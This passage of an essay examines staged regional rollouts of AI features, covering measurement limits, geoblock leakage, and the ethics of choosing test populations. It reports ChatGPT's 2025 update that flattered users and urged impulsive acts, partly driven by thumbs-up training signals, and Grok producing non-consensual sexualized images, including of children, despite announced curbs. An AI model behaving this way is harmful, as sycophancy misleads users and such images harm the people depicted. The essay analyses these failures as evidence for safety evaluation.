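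That promise is hard to reconcile with a gate, since the company must be willing to stop. The design also provides the least information at the first gate, when stopping would protect the most people. Assuming the same correlation and a great many users in every country, a comparison of the first five countries with the other 35 could detect a rise of about 16% or more. Once 20 countries have the feature and 20 do not, the company could detect a rise of about 11% or more. Using each country's earlier record would let the company detect smaller rises, but the first decision would still be the least certain.

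A company could reduce this problem by keeping a random control group inside each of the first countries, as in the spending assistant example. It would then have good evidence about effects on individual users from the start, and its evidence about effects on whole countries would improve as the rollout continued.

### Effects that need a whole community

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes effects that may emerge only when AI is used on a large scale, such as people's ideas and creative work becoming more alike. It adds that some effects are too small to notice in one person's use but become important across a society. A regional rollout can show such effects across a country, as Facebook's Explore test did for newspapers.

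Facebook's early history offers the best evidence of what researchers can learn this way. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before opening to the public in September 2006. Students needed an email address from a college that had access, so each college was a fairly well-defined region.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, worked out when Facebook reached each of 775 American colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that didn't have it yet. This method controls for permanent differences between colleges, such as harder courses, and for events that affected all students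 equally.

They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they estimate is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression by 2 percentage points, from a baseline of 25%. The effect was strongest among students whose characteristics put them at greater risk of mental illness, and it grew with time on the platform. The pattern suggested that Facebook made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

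Earlier experiments paid scattered individuals to use social media less. Someone who gives up Facebook on their own still has friends who use it, so such experiments cannot show what happens when a whole community adopts it. By contrast, the first 100 colleges to get Facebook had 86 users for every 100 undergraduates by September 2005.

The order of the launch is the study's main weakness. Facebook went to elite colleges first, partly because it had limited server capacity and partly to seem exclusive. The study therefore must assume that mental health would have followed parallel trends at all the colleges without Facebook. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that students in the first group of colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. Without that group, the estimate falls to 0.059 and is no longer statistically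 significant. It also loses significance without the last group. The result therefore depends heavily on comparing places like Harvard with community colleges.

The researchers replied that leaving out the first group could make the effect look too small, because its students were more vulnerable and had used Facebook the longest. They had also checked whether trends were diverging before Facebook arrived. In a separate analysis, they compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. Their conclusion seems plausible to me only as an average effect of early Facebook, and a random rollout order would have made it much more convincing.

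The answer also came late, in a study that Braghieri and colleagues published 16 years after Facebook had opened to everyone. Facebook had staged its launch for its own reasons, so the researchers had to reconstruct the dates it reached each college. They had a baseline only because a health association was already surveying students. To protect colleges' privacy, the association told them only the semester of each college's launch, so they left out responses from that semester for most of the analysis.

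A company that wants such evidence in time for a gate would have to start surveying people before the launch and record exactly when each region got the feature. It might still have to wait several semesters for the effect to build up. Social media had also changed a great deal by 2022, and the study could not directly measure the effects of features that Facebook had since added.

### When users like the problem

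A large, well-controlled trial can still mislead a company that measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

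By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. *OpenAI's Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI judged the update partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used as a new signal in training, so the trial rewarded some of the same behaviour that the training had encouraged. A trial with ten times as many users, or one covering an entire country, would probably have led OpenAI to the same wrong conclusion with greater confidence.

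A first region might still have limited the damage. The fault became obvious within three days of the full release, so a company watching one country closely might have caught it before the update reached other countries. But OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a company that reserves regional rollouts for major new features would probably have released it to everyone at once.

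OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block releases over behavioural problems, even when trial results look good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain updates early. In October it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The equivalent for a regional gate would be to include measures that do not depend on whether users are happy, such as a review of sample conversations by independent clinicians.

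### Misuse that waits for the full release

Experts on AI risk see similar strengths and weaknesses in staged release. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists to rate how well 27 safety measures would reduce four kinds of large-scale risk, and 76 completed the survey. The specialists worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They could also explain their reasoning.

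The measures included staged release, though the survey did not ask about staging by region. In their comments, multiple experts said that staging could reveal problems early and give developers time to improve their safeguards. Others objected that it could miss risks that appear only at a larger scale or among more diverse users, and that bad actors could wait for the full release. Some also warned that the early stages could give false assurance if they missed a major risk.

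Staging was not among the eight measures the researchers recommended as priorities, which included outside audits before release and the reporting of incidents and near misses. The researchers also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it, which favored every measure. Only 8% of respondents worked in industry. The comments are more useful as a list of arguments than as a measure of how many experts hold each view.

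A lack of attacks in the first region would be weak evidence that the spending assistant could resist them. A gang that has found a way to trick it could steal from 40,000 users now, which would alert the company, or wait until 10 million people have it. Some criminals would not wait, because a rival might use the same trick first. People trying to misuse the assistant may also be unable to get it in the first region unless they can disguise their location.

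The company would therefore have to pay people to attack the assistant rather than wait for criminals to do it. The same evidence could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management (2026)* notes growing interest in safety cases but considers it an open question whether they suit a technology that changes so fast. In a safety case for the assistant, three quiet months could support the claim that ordinary customers rarely lose money, but the company would need results from the attacks it paid for to support the claim that the assistant can withstand a determined gang.

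## Can a feature be kept inside a border?

A regional rollout protects later regions only if the feature and its effects stay out of them. People outside the first region may get access to the feature, or people inside it may use the feature in ways that harm others elsewhere. Researchers who have measured regional blocks have found that a good deal of use continues despite them. Even a perfect block on outside users would not prevent harm to other regions from use inside the first one.

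How much this second leak matters depends on who is harmed. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice, or a companion that makes someone dependent, mainly harms the person using it. A driverless taxi can hit a pedestrian, but only in a city where it drives. Malware, fake images and fraudulent messages can reach another continent in seconds. One feature can do several kinds of harm. If a fake shop tricks the spending assistant, the user loses money, but a thief who runs the assistant on stolen cards could harm cardholders anywhere.

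### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to them. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could compare them with programmers in Italy. They could do this with records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, because it logs the time of every public change.

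Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release (a finished version of a program that others can download) on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. The economists found no difference after that, and thought the programmers had probably lost time looking for ways round the ban.

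*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), the second version of the paper, replaced the first and reached different results. It used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared the four working days before the ban began with the four after. The ban had no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code and they were slow to spot the errors. Experienced programmers closed slightly fewer of the bug reports and tasks on their lists.

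*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, estimates that Italian programmers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. The three estimates use different samples and measure different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, they should discourage a company that hopes to judge a feature by comparing a few countries for a few days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also used data from the rest of the EU to estimate what Italians would have done online without the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day, and averaged 21 points higher over the week. One measure of anonymous browsing rose by about 9%, though a broader one hardly changed. These figures suggest that many people looked for a way round the ban, but they don't show how many reached ChatGPT.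 Many employers prohibit circumvention tools on work devices, so the ban may have been more effective in offices than at home.

### Blocks that lasted longer

Italy's ban was too short to show whether a block keeps working. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, where the government also restricts it. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific papers in *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024). Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve", so they trained a detector on abstracts before and after ChatGPT had polished them. They then ran the detector on papers posted online before journal publication.

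By August 2023 the detector found signs of ChatGPT in about 22% of papers from China and 11% of papers from countries with legal access. Demand might be higher where scientists have to write in a foreign language, so the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still no lower in the countries without access.

This is good evidence that determined professionals can get past a block, but weaker evidence that blocks have no effect. The detector infers use from wording, and scientists under pressure to publish in English have an unusually strong motive. Someone mildly curious about a new feature might give up at the first error message.

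American age-verification laws provide evidence about a much broader public. Since 2023, twenty-five states have required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked everyone in most of those states, while some of its biggest competitors ignored the law. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American adults. Software on their own devices collected the records, so they included visits by people who had disguised their location.

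| What happened to every 100 hours spent on the 25 largest sites | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites despite the block | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

Of the 50 hours that people had spent on restricted sites, they kept about 60% there after the block, moved 20% to competitors and gave up 20%. The pattern held in the second month. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them got round the block. The records leave out private browsing, and the researchers inferred circumvention from the time people still spent on restricted sites.

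Search data support the same conclusion. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) found that after three months, searches for the main site that complied with age-verification rules had fallen by 51%. Searches for a large site that did not comply had risen by 48%, and searches for VPNs had risen by 24%.

A new AI feature would probably leak less than this, because Pornhub's visitors were trying to keep something they already used and the site judged location by network address alone. A company can also check the account country and the payment card. To use the spending assistant, someone outside the first region would need a bank card from that region, which is much harder to get than a false location. But if a competitor offers a similar assistant everywhere, many people in later regions will use that one, and the delay will protect them only from the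 company's own product.

### Grok's worldwide block and its regional one

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok made and X spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

X first limited image editing to paying users, but only when they asked for it in public replies to Grok. According to TechSpot, free users could still edit images on the desktop site and in the app. On 14 January X announced stronger measures, which differed by type of request:

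- **Editing:** X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users worldwide.
- **Generating:** X said it would geoblock the creation of new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing. DW quotes the company as limiting this to "those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The United Kingdom was one of them.

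The measures were not very effective at first. The Washington Times (2026) found the next afternoon that free users could still edit images. Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) and told it that the people shown had not consented. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

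These failures had little to do with borders. X had announced curbs on Grok's public posts, but the private chatbot kept producing the images. The reporters also tested edits to existing images, so their results provide almost no evidence of how well the geoblock on new images worked. A company that withholds a feature from a region has to block it in every app, website and developer tool through which people there could reach the same model.

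Even a perfect geoblock could still have failed to protect victims, because it restricts users by their own location, and the person in the picture may live in another country. A man in a country without such a law could still generate a degrading image of a British politician and post it on X, where her constituents would see it. The worldwide block on editing was the better design for this harm, though X should have made it work in the private chatbot too.

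Regulators acted country by country. Malaysia and Indonesia were the first to block Grok altogether, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, and California opened an investigation on the day of X's announcement. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began an investigation in January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue, and it was still issuing updates in October (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Vergnolle points out that existing EU law required X to assess the risks of its service every year, and that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok.

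### Licences that exclude Europeans

A company can't geoblock an open-weight model such as GPT-2 once people have downloaded it, but it can still set legal terms. Meta did this with Llama models that handle images as well as text. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies whose main place of business is there. According to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*, Meta again blamed regulatory uncertainty, this time over the EU's AI Act.

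Such a clause can deter a company that has something to lose if Meta sues. A German carmaker's lawyers, for example, are unlikely to approve a product built on a model that the carmaker has no right to use. Meta can also restrict downloads. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* found that the official download page for an earlier version, Llama 3.2, blocked people in the EU.

The clause can't stop someone from running a copy obtained elsewhere, and a fraudster who is already breaking the law won't worry about a licence. Meta has no reliable way to check where a user is domiciled, just as Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in June 2026. If the model turns out to be dangerous, Meta can end people's right to use it but can't delete their copies.

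The clause still allows Europeans some access to the model. It exempts people who use a finished product, so an American company can build an app on Llama 4 and offer it in Paris. Meta also explains that EU residents who work for a company based elsewhere may use the models for that job. These exceptions make sense if Meta wanted to limit its legal exposure, but they would be strange in a safety measure, because a flaw in the model would still reach Europeans through the American app.

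### Where a border limits harm and where it only buys time

A border works best for features tied to a physical place. A driverless taxi company, for example, controls where its cars operate, so it can offer rides in Austin without offering them in Lyon. A border also works fairly well for features whose harms fall mainly on their users. Some people in regions where the feature hasn't launched will bypass the block, but they will probably be far fewer than the number who would use it after a local launch, and most will have sought it out. Children are an important exception, since a parent's account or an older friend may give them access they did not seek.

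Releasing a feature in one region first mostly just delays a harm that can cross borders at once. Suppose one person in a million would use a new coding agent to write malware. Opening it to 5 million people would give it to five such criminals, compared with 1,000 if a billion people had it. But if 60% of the other 995 got round the regional block, about 600 criminals would have the agent, and even the first five could attack computers in any country. Criminals may well be more persistent in getting round a block than Pornhub's visitors. The delay still helps if the company uses it to find the attacks and warn the people who defend those computers.

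With open weights, the first region is in effect the whole world.

### How leaks distort the comparison

Leaks also distort the evidence from the first region, usually by making a harmful feature look safer than it is. If harm is proportional to use, and use in the waiting countries is a fraction L of use in the first ones, the company will measure only 1 − L of the true effect. *Beyond Code* raises the same problem with Italy's ban, since Italians who kept using ChatGPT made the difference between countries look smaller.

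A smaller difference is harder to detect, so the sample must be 1/(1 − L)² times as large. To detect that the voice companion raises signs of psychosis or mania by a tenth, the company needed at least 23 countries with the companion and 23 without, assuming no leaks and the same variation between countries as earlier.

| Use in waiting countries, compared with the first ones | Measured rise | Countries needed in each group |
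|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 23 |
| 10% | 9% | 28 |
| 30% | 7% | 46 |
| 60% | 4% | about 140 |

The last row would take about 280 countries, more than exist. If the company can estimate L, for instance by counting accounts whose payment card and network address are from different countries, it can correct the estimated effect by dividing the measured rise by 1 − L. The correction doesn't restore the lost precision. It also assumes that people who get round the block are as vulnerable as everyone else, but people who go to that much trouble for a voice companion may be lonelier than most.

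Comparing countries can fail completely when harms cross borders. If criminals in the first region use a feature to write scam messages and send them evenly around the world, fraud rises by the same amount in every country, so the comparison shows no difference however many people lose money. The company would have to trace individual scams back to the feature, using its own logs and reports from banks and police in countries where the feature has not launched.

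## Is it fair to make one population the test bed?

In a regional rollout, people in the first region meet a feature's faults before anyone else does. The objection is that they bear the risk without having agreed to it, while people in later regions get a safer feature as a result. This objection combines four complaints: the company did not ask for consent; it chose these people for a bad reason, such as the weak courts in their region; it gained far more from them than they got in return; and people harmed by the feature had no remedy. A company could answer one of these complaints and still be guilty of the rest.

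### Rules from medical research

Medical researchers have spent decades writing rules that address all four complaints, after scandals in which doctors experimented on prisoners and poor patients. Most of these rules do not bind a company that launches an app, but they are the most developed answers available.

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, requires researchers to get free and informed consent from every participant who is able to give it. The 2024 revision also calls for researchers to involve communities before, during and after a study. Tapping "agree" on an app's terms of service is far from informed consent, because few people read the terms.

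The classic statement on choosing research subjects is the Belmont Report of 1979, which an American national commission wrote after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. It tells researchers to check whether they are choosing a group because its members are easy to reach, in a weak position or easy to manipulate, rather than for reasons connected with the problem under study. By that standard, a company has a good reason to try a malaria assistant first in a country with a lot of malaria, but not to try a companion chatbot there because the regulator is unlikely to notice. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki adds that excluding vulnerable groups can also harm them, so researchers have to weigh that harm against the risk of including them.

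Exploitation is harder to define. The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) say that research in a low-resource setting must respond to the health needs or priorities of the people there. Sponsors must also make every effort to give those people any resulting product as soon as possible. In 2002 a group of researchers and ethicists, many of them African, objected to making access to the product the test of fairness. On their "fair benefits" view, exploitation depends on how much a community benefits, not on the kind of benefit. A community could choose clinics, training or a share of the revenue instead, provided that it can bargain freely and that the terms are public, so that other communities can compare them. This view fits software fairly well, because a successful AI feature will probably reach the first region anyway, so a promise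 to sell it there adds little.

The Declaration requires compensation and treatment for participants harmed by the research. Before a clinical trial starts, its sponsors must also arrange for participants to keep getting a successful treatment after the trial if they still need it.

### Sixteen conditions for trying a technology on society

Medical research rules assume that the researcher knows who the subjects are and roughly what might happen to them. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel adapted these rules to technologies for which neither is known. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) defines a technology as experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks from that experience.

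Van de Poel thinks individual consent fails for such technologies for three reasons. It may be impossible to identify everyone the technology could affect. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. And the information a rational person would want may not exist yet. He therefore replaces individual consent with several other protections, which are among the 16 conditions he derives from four principles of medical ethics. The table applies them to the company's planned release of the spending assistant.

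| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions, in brief | The spending assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor, with privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible; do not undermine resilience | Mostly met |
| Doing good | Expect a social benefit; divide responsibilities clearly | Partly met |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform people; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let people influence the test; let them withdraw | Mostly missing |
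| Justice | Protect vulnerable people, leave them out or make sure they particularly benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; reverse harm or compensate for it | Partly met |

The company does well on the first row because its plan already includes the good engineering those conditions describe. But the plan doesn't require it to tell users that they are in a test, and no public body has approved the test. Users can presumably turn the assistant off, but a small hotel can't turn it off to stop a stream of mistaken bookings.

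The plan's gate also requires the company to have refunded every loss above $500, but it doesn't cover smaller losses, and losing $400 could leave someone unable to pay their rent. People with dementia or serious debts may need a lower spending limit, or may be better off outside the test.

Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, not as an item on a checklist, and he expects people to revise the conditions with experience. He also warns that, under his substitute for consent, a majority could approve a test that sacrifices a minority. He includes the conditions on influence, withdrawal and justice partly to prevent this.

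### Launching everywhere is an experiment too

A defender of regional rollouts can reply that a worldwide launch is worse. Van de Poel himself regards any introduction of a new technology as an experiment, whatever its makers call it. Launching the spending assistant worldwide would enrol 10 million people instead of 40,000, with no control group and no more consent. The hidden flaw imagined earlier would then harm 10,000 people rather than 40, so anyone who objects to the regional rollout should object more strongly to a worldwide launch.

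People often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. In 2019 the American bioethicist Michelle Meyer and her colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist, and either prints it on their badges or hangs it on the wall. Participants generally found either policy acceptable for all patients, but they were much less happy with a director who randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which saved more lives. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* calls this the "A/B illusion", after "A/B tests", the industry's name for such comparisons. It also notes that social media platforms don't ask users to consent to these tests and rarely disclose them.

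Nina Mazar and colleagues repeated the original experiment once and tried six variations, and concluded that experiment aversion was neither generalizable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the exact repetition had reproduced the effect perfectly. The variations had changed several things at once, including how many hospitals each person rated. The aversion seems to be real in scenarios like the original, but it is uncertain whether it extends to others.

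Showing that the aversion is common and irrational would answer only part of the objection. Meyer's participants were comparing two policies they would have accepted separately, but many people would not accept an assistant with an unknown risk of fraud under any rollout plan. And a hospital that draws lots has no reason to prefer one patient to another, whereas a company picks its first region on purpose, so the people there can fairly ask why it picked them.

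The company could also do more testing before it releases the feature to anyone, so a worldwide launch isn't the only alternative to a regional one. A researcher recommended this in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which also quotes the opposing view of Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Mehdi is right that some faults appear only in use, but van de Poel's first condition still requires a company to use the other reasonable ways of finding faults before it tests on the public.

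Staging can also make a company less careful. Executives who would never accept 10,000 serious losses might accept 40, but each of the 40,000 users in the first region faces the same one-in-1,000 risk either way. If the company would have fixed the flaw before a worldwide launch, being able to start with a small region has made those users worse off.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI tool on its patients in unusual detail. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for a year, provide most of the care. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes Penda's patients as coming from every social class, including many from informal settlements. The tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name. It then shows a green,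 yellow or red light, and the clinician must acknowledge a red warning before going on.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The trial covered 39,849 visits, and 108 doctors rated a sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Later, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

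Kenya's health ministry, its digital health agency, Nairobi County and an ethics committee all approved the study. The committee did not require patients to consent specifically to the study, reasoning that Penda was rolling out the tool anyway and that the researchers used only routine records with the names removed. This argument resembles WHO's defence of the malaria vaccine pilots and has the same weakness, because Penda had split its clinicians at random. Patients could keep their records out of the study by not signing Penda's general consent form, and in about 22% of eligible visits the patient had not agreed to it. But the form covered data and follow-up calls, and declining it did not affect whether the patient's clinician had the tool.

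A second trial began four days after the first study ended. Its researchers asked patients for written consent and told them that clinicians would use an AI tool (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
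| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Patients' consent | Penda's general form | Written consent to the trial |
| Safety oversight | Penda's own incident reports | Independent board that could recommend stopping |
| Funder | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis | Gates Foundation |
| Main result | Fewer errors in clinicians' notes | No significant change in treatment failure |

The second trial shows that specific consent was practical, at least with research assistants in the clinics. Its result was less favorable, with treatment failing for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in failures, but that figure appears only after adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, and it could be due to chance. Bilal Mateen, one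 of the researchers, said detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people (14 times as many as took part).

Some patients clearly benefited. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told the American radio network NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

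There was also a late warning about the tool's safety. Penda had introduced an earlier version of AI Consult in February 2024 and audited 100 cases itself. It could assess 99 of the tool's answers and rated none unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate review, in which trained Kenyan doctors examined 1,469 cases from July to September 2024. They judged that 7.8% of the answers contained actively harmful advice, and that in 67 cases the clinician had at least partly adopted it. The researchers found no patient who came to harm as a result.

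If 7.8% of answers were harmful, an audit of 99 would find none only about once in 3,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for Penda's clean audit. More likely, the two groups of reviewers applied different standards, and some of the later verdicts were judgement calls, since one reviewer gave 10 of the 37 most serious ones. Penda advertised for the later reviewers on 30 January 2025, the same day it began giving the new version to half its clinicians. By then the old version had been in use for almost a year. The new version worked differently, so the findings only partly apply to it, but patients would have been better protected if the outside review had come first.

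Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon who did not take part in either study, asks three questions about any health AI in Africa: who designed it, who owns the data, and who is accountable when it fails (Okumu, 2026, *The 3-question test African health AI fails quite often*). He had spent months with a foreign transcription tool that could not follow a mother in Kibera when she switched between Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi slang.

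AI Consult does well on the first question, because Penda's own clinicians helped to design it over many rounds. It does worse on the third, because clinicians kept full responsibility for their decisions in the trial and Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the product was outside its remit. Okumu argues that if only the local clinician using the tool answers for a mistake, "the governance is a fiction". That seems harsh for a trial with an independent safety board, but such a board disbands when the trial ends. Mateen hopes to take the tool to other countries, where there will be no such board and the question of who answers for mistakes will come up again.

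### Horizon 1000 and the unfairness of going last

In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes the programme as a pilot that begins in Rwanda. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria are to follow.

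Bill Gates answers the complaint about selection by arguing that exclusion would be unfair. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI will go to rich countries if it takes its normal course, and that this "would be a great injustice". Africa has the world's most overloaded health workers, so it has the most to gain. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki raises the same concern about exclusion, and RTS,S shows how much harm a delay can do when a product works. Gates's argument is weaker for a product that might not work. The Penda trial, funded by the foundation he chairs, did not find that patients recovered better.

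Rwanda has reasons of its own to go first. Paula Ingabire, its technology minister, told the World Economic Forum that about 70% of the cases its community health workers see are malaria, and that the government wants a tool to help more than 60,000 of these workers diagnose it. Africa Briefing's *Rwanda to pilot AI healthcare in clinics* adds that the country had already presented itself as a regional laboratory for health innovation, with drone deliveries and nationwide electronic records. These are good reasons by the Belmont standard. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund, a large financier of health programmes, gave a less comfortable one. Cullinan reports his view that poorer countries may adopt AI faster than rich ones, which have more regulation and more jobs threatened by AI. He was making a prediction, but a company could use the same differences to decide where a test would meet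 the least resistance.

Some critics in Rwanda are more worried about whether the tools will suit the people there. In Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026), Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan AI company Digital Umuganda, said that efforts are under way to develop AI in Kinyarwanda, the language most Rwandans speak. He considers tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda a serious barrier to effective care. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a cautious plan, also involving his company, to record consultations between health workers and patients in two Rwandan districts and study whether language models could have helped. Such an observational study can expose bad advice before it affects anyone's treatment, which is what van de Poel's first condition calls for.

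Other critics doubt that AI is what the clinics need most. A commentary by International Health Policies cites a survey of 47 African countries that found 1.55 health workers per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that WHO recommends. Tech Policy Press' *Lessons from Nigeria and Kenya on digital colonialism in AI health messaging* warns that AI projects may serve companies or donors' timetables more than patients. The "fair benefits" view also depends on a health ministry being able to turn down a donor. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, notes that the programme arrived about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency. A ministry that has just lost a major donor is badly placed to refuse a new one.

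### Worldcoin and the price of a signature

Worldcoin, which Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to prove that they are human and gives them cryptocurrency in return. It is an identity scheme rather than an AI feature, but it shows how weak a safeguard individual consent can be. *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, from the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, reports that more than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of the launch there. They made up a quarter of Worldcoin's customers worldwide, and each received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings.

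Worldcoin offered Kenyans cryptocurrency worth roughly $50 to have their irises scanned. According to IAPP's *Worldcoin case a watershed moment for data protection in Kenya*, the privacy notice was in English, the main language of fewer than 4% of Kenyans. The government suspended the scheme in August 2023.

Kenyan organisations then went to court, including the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, and the Law Society of Kenya (Kenya Law, *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US)*, 2025). On 5 May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled that the collection had been unlawful. According to allAfrica's *Court Orders Worldcoin to Delete Kenyans' Biometric Data*, she found that Worldcoin had not properly assessed the risks to people's data and that consent obtained with cryptocurrency was invalid. The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data* quotes her as saying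 that in place of informed consent "there was financial inducement". The law firm Michalsons says the company had seven days to delete the data under the data protection commissioner's supervision. The Katiba Institute later welcomed the deletion and the commissioner's enforcement of it.

The ruling provided a real remedy, but it came 21 months after the suspension and depended on organisations with lawyers. It also makes it harder to share the gains of a test. Fair benefits require a company to give the first region something valuable, but paying people for their consent can make that consent invalid. A company could avoid this problem by funding clinics or consumer advice for everyone in the region, whether or not they use the feature.

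### Who can say yes for a region?

Users can accept risks for themselves if they understand them, but not on behalf of others, such as a hotel that receives mistaken bookings or a stranger who gets a scam message written with the feature.

Regulators understand the subject better than most users, but they can act only within their powers. Kenya's device regulator, for example, found that AI Consult was outside its scope. Legislatures have the broadest authority, but they are slow, and few would debate a single app. They could instead pass standing rules on which tests need a permit, who grants it and who can stop the test. A regulator would then approve each test, and users would still decide whether to join.

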